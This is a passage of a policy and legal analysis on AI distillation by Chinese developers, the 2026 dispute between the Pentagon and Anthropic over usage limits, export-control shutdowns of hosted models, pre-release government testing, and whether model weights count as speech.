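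Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index. Companies that depended on copying would trail, but so would companies with far fewer chips, which means the gap alone doesn't show whether Chinese companies depend on copying.

Events in November 2026 came close to a natural test of how much distillation matters. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's tighter blocks on distillation, together with new American limits on overseas data centres, were delaying Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Because both happened at once, their effects are hard to separate. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip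 curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That suggests chips matter a great deal, though Moonshot has an obvious reason not to emphasise distillation.

On the public evidence, distillation probably saves Chinese developers time and money, especially on skills they haven't yet built themselves. That evidence isn't enough to support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the developers' strategy.

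### What a copier controls

A copier gets less of the original model than a thief of weights does, but has more freedom to use what it gets.

| Power | Thief of weights | Copier through answers |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The exact model | Some of its abilities, in a different model |
| Run | The stolen model, in private | Its own model freely; the original only while its accounts last |
| Change | The stolen copy | Its own model |
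| Grant or refuse access | The stolen copy only | Its own model, including by publishing the weights |
| Stop | The stolen copy only | Its own model only |
| Take the income | Little from open sales | All it can earn from its own model |

Moonshot AI can sell Kimi K3 openly under its own name, which a thief could hardly do with stolen weights. A copier must also have its own researchers and training system, so it can build a successor, which many thieves could not. But a copier can't distill a model it can't query, so a developer that keeps its best model for internal use is safe from distillation, though its weights could still be stolen.

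A developer whose model is copied through its answers can still refuse access to the original, a power that theft of the weights would largely defeat. It can close accounts, but Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 at once and replaced those it lost. Customers can also reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where Anthropic may not see their requests. If a copier publishes the weights of its copy, other companies can distil from that model without contacting the original developer.

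The September advisory suggests quietly giving suspected copiers slightly worse answers. This might spoil their training data without alerting them. But some suspects will be honest customers who use the model unusually heavily, and they will have no way of knowing why their answers got worse. Toner (2026), one of the directors who dismissed Altman, told the Senate that developers have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

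### An experiment that would measure the effect

CNAS describes the ideal experiment as training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outside researchers have neither the model nor the data, and full-sized training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

In a smaller experiment, researchers could take open-weight models of several sizes and train one version of each on answers from the best closed model, a second on answers from the best open model, and a third on the model's own filtered answers. All three would then go through the same reinforcement learning. The second version matters because a company that lost access to Claude would presumably switch to an open model rather than train without a teacher model. The researchers would need permission from OpenAI or Anthropic to train on answers from that company's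 model.

Researchers should report how much more computing the other two versions need to match the first on tests written after the training ended. If they need five times as much, distillation from closed models explains a large part of how rivals keep up. If they need only a tenth more, rivals would be nearly as good without it. Repeating the experiment with and without the hidden reasoning would show how much a developer gains by protecting it. To check the result against real releases, researchers could compare companies that lost only their access to American models with companies that also lost their chips.

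## Can a government override the developer?

In 2026, American officials helped developers guard their models against Chinese copiers. That year they also shut one developer out of military work, made it withdraw two models worldwide and reportedly asked two developers to pause some of their research. Developers and the government disagreed each time, and most of the disputes ended up in court.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

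American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down, based mostly on undisputed facts. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines choose and attack targets on their own. Only the contract enforced these limits. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of preventing prohibited uses.

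That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to replace its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

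Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how Anthropic could be both a supply-chain risk and essential to national security.

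Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the label and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

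The government gave its written reasons in four pages. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, warned in a 2 March memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and called the company an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why two courts disagreed

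Hegseth based the label on two statutes, so Anthropic had to fight it in two courts. One statute, from 2010, concerns the Pentagon's national security systems, and Anthropic challenged its use before Judge Rita Lin in California. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

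Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Under the 2010 law, a supply-chain risk is the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The government retreated from its main argument after Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has it. Officials also conceded procedural errors, and the record contained no evidence that they had considered a milder measure, which the law requires them to do.

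She did not grant everything Anthropic asked for. She left the Pentagon free to buy AI from any company, and she rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not shown that he lacked the authority.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. The 2018 law also refers to sabotage and malicious functions, but adds people who "otherwise manipulate" a system to "deny" its operation. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully control and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On that reading, a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without bad intent.

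Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority relied on evidence that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The judges also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation.

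The record in California makes some of this evidence look weaker. The refusals discussed there involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the government acted, Amodei had also confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the Pentagon's use of Claude in what was apparently the same operation.

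Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, fears that ordinary licence terms could now get a supplier banned.

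Henderson's reading fits the wording better, because sabotage and malicious functions both involve bad intent, and a general phrase at the end of such a list normally covers similar things. But the majority has a practical point, because a soldier whose software refuses an instruction has the same problem whatever the supplier's motive.

The two rulings conflict less in practice than in their reasoning. The D.C. Circuit's decision keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, while Lin's protects Anthropic's other business. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described much the same division after the courts' preliminary rulings in April, when Anthropic could not get defence contracts, but other agencies could use Claude, and defence contractors could use it in work that wasn't for the Pentagon. The distinction is worth a lot of money to Anthropic, which gave evidence that the full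 set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court could rehear the case and still reach the same decision.

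### NSPM-11 and models already in military use

Michael feared that a supplier might interfere with a model during a mission. Trump turned that concern into general policy on 5 June, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or prevent its use. They must also ensure that no company can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

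The memorandum's legal basis is the president's authority over agencies and what they buy. It does not bind developers directly, so they have little to challenge in court. They can accept the contract terms that follow from it or give up the business. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expected agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements.

A developer's promise not to switch off a model would not satisfy this policy, because the developer could break it. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can always turn it off, so the policy favours putting a copy of the weights on machines that the government or its contractors control. Claude Gov already worked this way, so Anthropic, which the Pentagon had just banned, seems to have met most of the new standard. It is less clear how the policy applies to refusals trained into the weights. If Claude declines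 a task, Anthropic has arguably prevented a use of the system, though it did so months earlier and without touching the government's copy.

The power to approve changes also gives the government less control than it seems to. According to the evidence before Lin, Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. The government can refuse the replacement and keep running the old model, but it cannot improve that model. Trump also told agencies to speed up the purchase of models from several suppliers, which gives them better alternatives when they dislike one supplier's next version.

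Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, and this extends to subcontractors. But an agency head can grant an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, and must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. An agency can therefore keep buying a model it needs from a supplier that breaks the rules.

### The letter that shut down two models

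A week after that memorandum, the government used a different law to restrict access to Anthropic's newest models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June, the day after Amazon reportedly told officials about a jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the letter ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Within hours, Anthropic had withdrawn both models for everyone.

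A ban on foreign users became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic cannot reliably tell its users' nationalities. It can often guess where a connection comes from, but a French student in Boston looks like an American one. Many people also reach Claude through an employer's account. Even a passport check that stopped 99 of every 100 foreign users would have let in 10,000 if a million had tried, and each could have counted as a violation. The check would also have taken time to build, whereas Anthropic could switch the models off that evening.

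Neither the letter nor its legal basis is public. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Commerce normally makes a new export rule by publishing a proposal and inviting comments. Under the 2018 act it can instead privately inform one company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that a particular activity now needs a licence. The company must immediately stop the activity until it has a licence, which Commerce can refuse.

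Commerce has often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security found no precedent for one this broad, and Rozenshtein calls it the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which is how the order could cover Anthropic's own staff.

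It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The answer depends on what the Commerce Department thought was leaving the country.

| What counts as the export | Who would lose access | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who can reach them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack | Foreigners who ask for them | A total ban is justified only if Anthropic's filters don't work |
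| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | Export controls have not traditionally covered online software |

The law applies most clearly to the weights, but controlling them would not restrict customers and might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. The argument that the law also covers the model's answers is plausible, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items. But it depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate, which the two sides disputed.

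Commerce would have the most trouble defending control of all access. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The vote suggests that existing law doesn't cover such use, though supporters could say they only wanted to remove doubt. Just Security also describes the "is informed" power as covering activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The public complaint about Fable 5 concerned cyberattacks, so Commerce would have had to connect those to such weapons or find another power.

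Anthropic complied first because wilful violations of export law can lead to prison. A lawsuit challenged the order on 23 June, but both models were available again on 1 July, reportedly in return for stronger safeguards and early access to future models. Eight days was far too short for a court to settle what counts as an export, so the models returned without a ruling that the order was unlawful and without the government having to defend it at trial.

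### Voluntary access before release

Early access was already government policy under Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order directs officials to design classified tests of models' hacking skills, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls this the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

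The 30 days come before a developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", not before public release. The order doesn't limit how long only the partners may have the model, so ordinary customers could wait much longer than a month.

Trump included a clause saying that nothing in this section of the order authorises compulsory licensing. The clause doesn't restrict the government's powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of them ten days later. The order also says that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer probably couldn't enforce the clause in court.

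Officials had 60 days to design the framework but still had not published it in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system and notes that nobody outside it knows which models it covers, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. By then, OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

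According to some reports, officials now choose who gets early access. That goes beyond the order, under which developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. But even a shared choice may give developers little influence after the events of June. Suppose a developer would lose 10 by accepting the government's list of partners, while refusing carries a one-in-four chance of a shutdown in which it would lose 60. The expected loss from refusing is 15, so the developer accepts. Officials don't need to threaten a shutdown, because the developer remembers what happened to Fable 5. Large developers may also agree because, according to the chokepoint argument, official approval helps them against smaller rivals.

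### A request, a lawsuit and China's limits

In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and restrict further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. While testing unreleased models, both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The NSA reportedly made a request, and no public legal order accompanied it.

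The companies issued a joint statement on 5 December. They had told the government first, were withholding their methods and had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause. They would have had good reasons for this secrecy even if nobody had asked for it, so the public record doesn't show how much influence the NSA had.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies. The NSA has a stronger case for keeping the methods secret than for stopping the work. Each extra person who knows a method could leak it, but defenders need the work to continue so that they can learn what else is broken before an attacker does. The NSA also breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, which gives it another reason to want few people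 to know the methods.

State governments have fewer ways to act quickly. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. California and Delaware had obtained their conditions on OpenAI's restructuring by agreement, but California now has to persuade a court. That could take years, whereas the Commerce letter took hours. But OpenAI will see the evidence and can answer it in public, and a judge will explain the result.

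China has reportedly limited foreign travel by AI staff and foreign takeovers of AI companies. These limits affect people and companies more than models. They would not recall Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can already download, but they help keep the people who can build its successors in the country. If it had lasted, the American order of June would have done nearly the opposite, by shutting foreign researchers out of the models they worked on. China's approach has drawbacks too, since talented people may avoid an employer that restricts their travel.

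### Who should decide

The government's argument is strongest on military matters. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that control of operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that balancing the competing risks is up to the president and the Pentagon. Voters can remove a president, and officials know about secret threats that a company doesn't know about.

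Anthropic replies that it never tried to command anyone. It declined to sell its product for two purposes, partly because it thought the product would perform badly, and a developer that has tested a model knows more about how it fails than a general does. The Pentagon could have bought a different model, and Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so the government didn't need the label to get AI without limits. But it had a reason to keep Claude out of systems that contractors build for it, since a restriction can be hidden several suppliers down the chain. That reason doesn't apply to a contractor that uses Claude for its own accounting.

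Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that the ruling leaves American businesses open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Losing government contracts isn't by itself a punishment, as the government can argue, but Hegseth also tried to take away Anthropic's private customers.

The June shutdown is different because a model on public sale can harm people who never agreed to any contract. Somebody needs the power to stop a dangerous product quickly. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei also argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism. His dispute with the government over Fable 5 was therefore about evidence and procedure.

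Critics have the better argument on procedure. Rozenshtein, who filed a brief for Anthropic in the Pentagon case, wants Congress to set standards and a defined process before the government orders more models turned on or off. Just Security asks why Commerce singled out Anthropic and objects that private directives leave everyone else guessing. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company, which makes the suspicion of revenge harder to dismiss. But even if officials wanted revenge, the jailbreak may still have been a sound reason for the order.

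Commerce could have published the standard it applied and shown the jailbreak method only to a judge, in private. That would have addressed the concern that publishing the details would teach attackers how to use the jailbreak.

### Are weights speech?

If Congress required a licence to publish a model's weights, developers would probably argue that the law violated the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means making people get permission before they speak.

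The closest cases concern encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that export licences for encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. A second appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court accepted that code is speech but allowed the government to restrict what the code does.

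Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. Programmers write code and learn from reading each other's, while nobody writes individual weights or can read trillions of them. But researchers exchange weights to study how models work, and a ban on publication would prevent much of that research. A court that followed *Corley* would probably ask whether the rule was aimed at what the weights can do, served an important purpose and restricted no more speech than necessary. A licence requirement for models that make it much easier to build a biological weapon would have a reasonable chance of being upheld, and a better one than a requirement covering every model above a certain size.

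The procedure would matter too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a system for licensing speech must provide prompt decisions and quick court review. A private letter with no published standard would be unlikely to meet that test.

Orders about hosted access raise a somewhat different question, because users receive text they can read. Foreigners abroad have little protection under the American constitution, but the shutdown in June also cut off Americans, who could claim an interest in what they read. Anthropic's case against the Pentagon doesn't depend on either argument, because punishing a company for its opinions is unlawful whether or not its product is speech.

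### Which powers the government gained

The American measures of 2026 mostly affected two of the six powers, stopping a model and refusing access to it.

| Power | What the measures gave the government | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Nothing | A contract, a court order or a new law |
| Run | Nothing new; contracts already let the Pentagon run Claude Gov | The weights, chips and staff |
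| Change | A say over changes to models that national security agencies use | A developer willing to train the next version |
| Grant or refuse access | The power to exclude foreigners and defence contractors, and a share in choosing early users | For a permanent system, probably an act of Congress |
| Stop | The power to shut down a hosted model within hours | A way to reach copies outside its control |
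| Take the income | Nothing directly, though it can cut the income off | A tax or a share in the company |

The second row needs a qualification, because the Pentagon does control a copy of Claude that Anthropic cannot switch off, but it got that copy by agreement, and the 2026 orders required it to stop using the copy. Executive Order 14409 provides for government "access" to unreleased models but does not specify whether that includes the weights. If the unpublished framework requires developers to hand over weights, the first two rows of the table would change.

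Officials acted as if they knew that excluding a developer has limits. In April, while the government was still defending the label in court, the NSA and NASA had reportedly begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model. The government could ban Anthropic, but it had no model of its own with the same abilities.

Using the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened, would have gone further. The limits in Claude Gov were only contractual, so an order to supply it without them might have worked immediately, with no new training. Removing refusals from the weights would have required Anthropic's engineers, who could have worked slowly or quit. Seizing the weights would have been expensive, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property.

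### Rulings and laws that would settle the boundary

The Pentagon case could settle whether a supplier can count as a supply-chain risk because of a limit it states openly. If the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court upholds the September ruling, any company that sells AI to the government will have a strong reason to accept every lawful use. If Henderson's view prevails, the Pentagon can still refuse to buy a model with limits, but it can't use the supply-chain-risk law to stop its contractors from buying it.

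For hosted models, the most useful question to settle would be whether remote access is an export. A court could settle it, or the Senate could pass the Remote Access Security Act. Even then, a lawful ban on foreign users could shut out Americans again unless developers can check nationality. A licensing statute could avoid this by letting the government stop a dangerous model for everybody, provided the statute specified which models it covered, who would assess them, how quickly the government had to decide and where a developer could appeal.

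The current cases probably won't decide whether weights are speech, because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights. A court would reach that question only if a developer wanted to release a model openly and a government forbade it. Amazon or another American company with open weights would be a more natural plaintiff than Anthropic.

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to give priority to defence orders, but it isn't clear that he can make a developer supply a product on terms it has never offered, or train a model to do something it now refuses. If courts allowed that, the government would gain the power to order a developer to change a model, not only to stop one, though it would still depend on the developer's staff to do the work.
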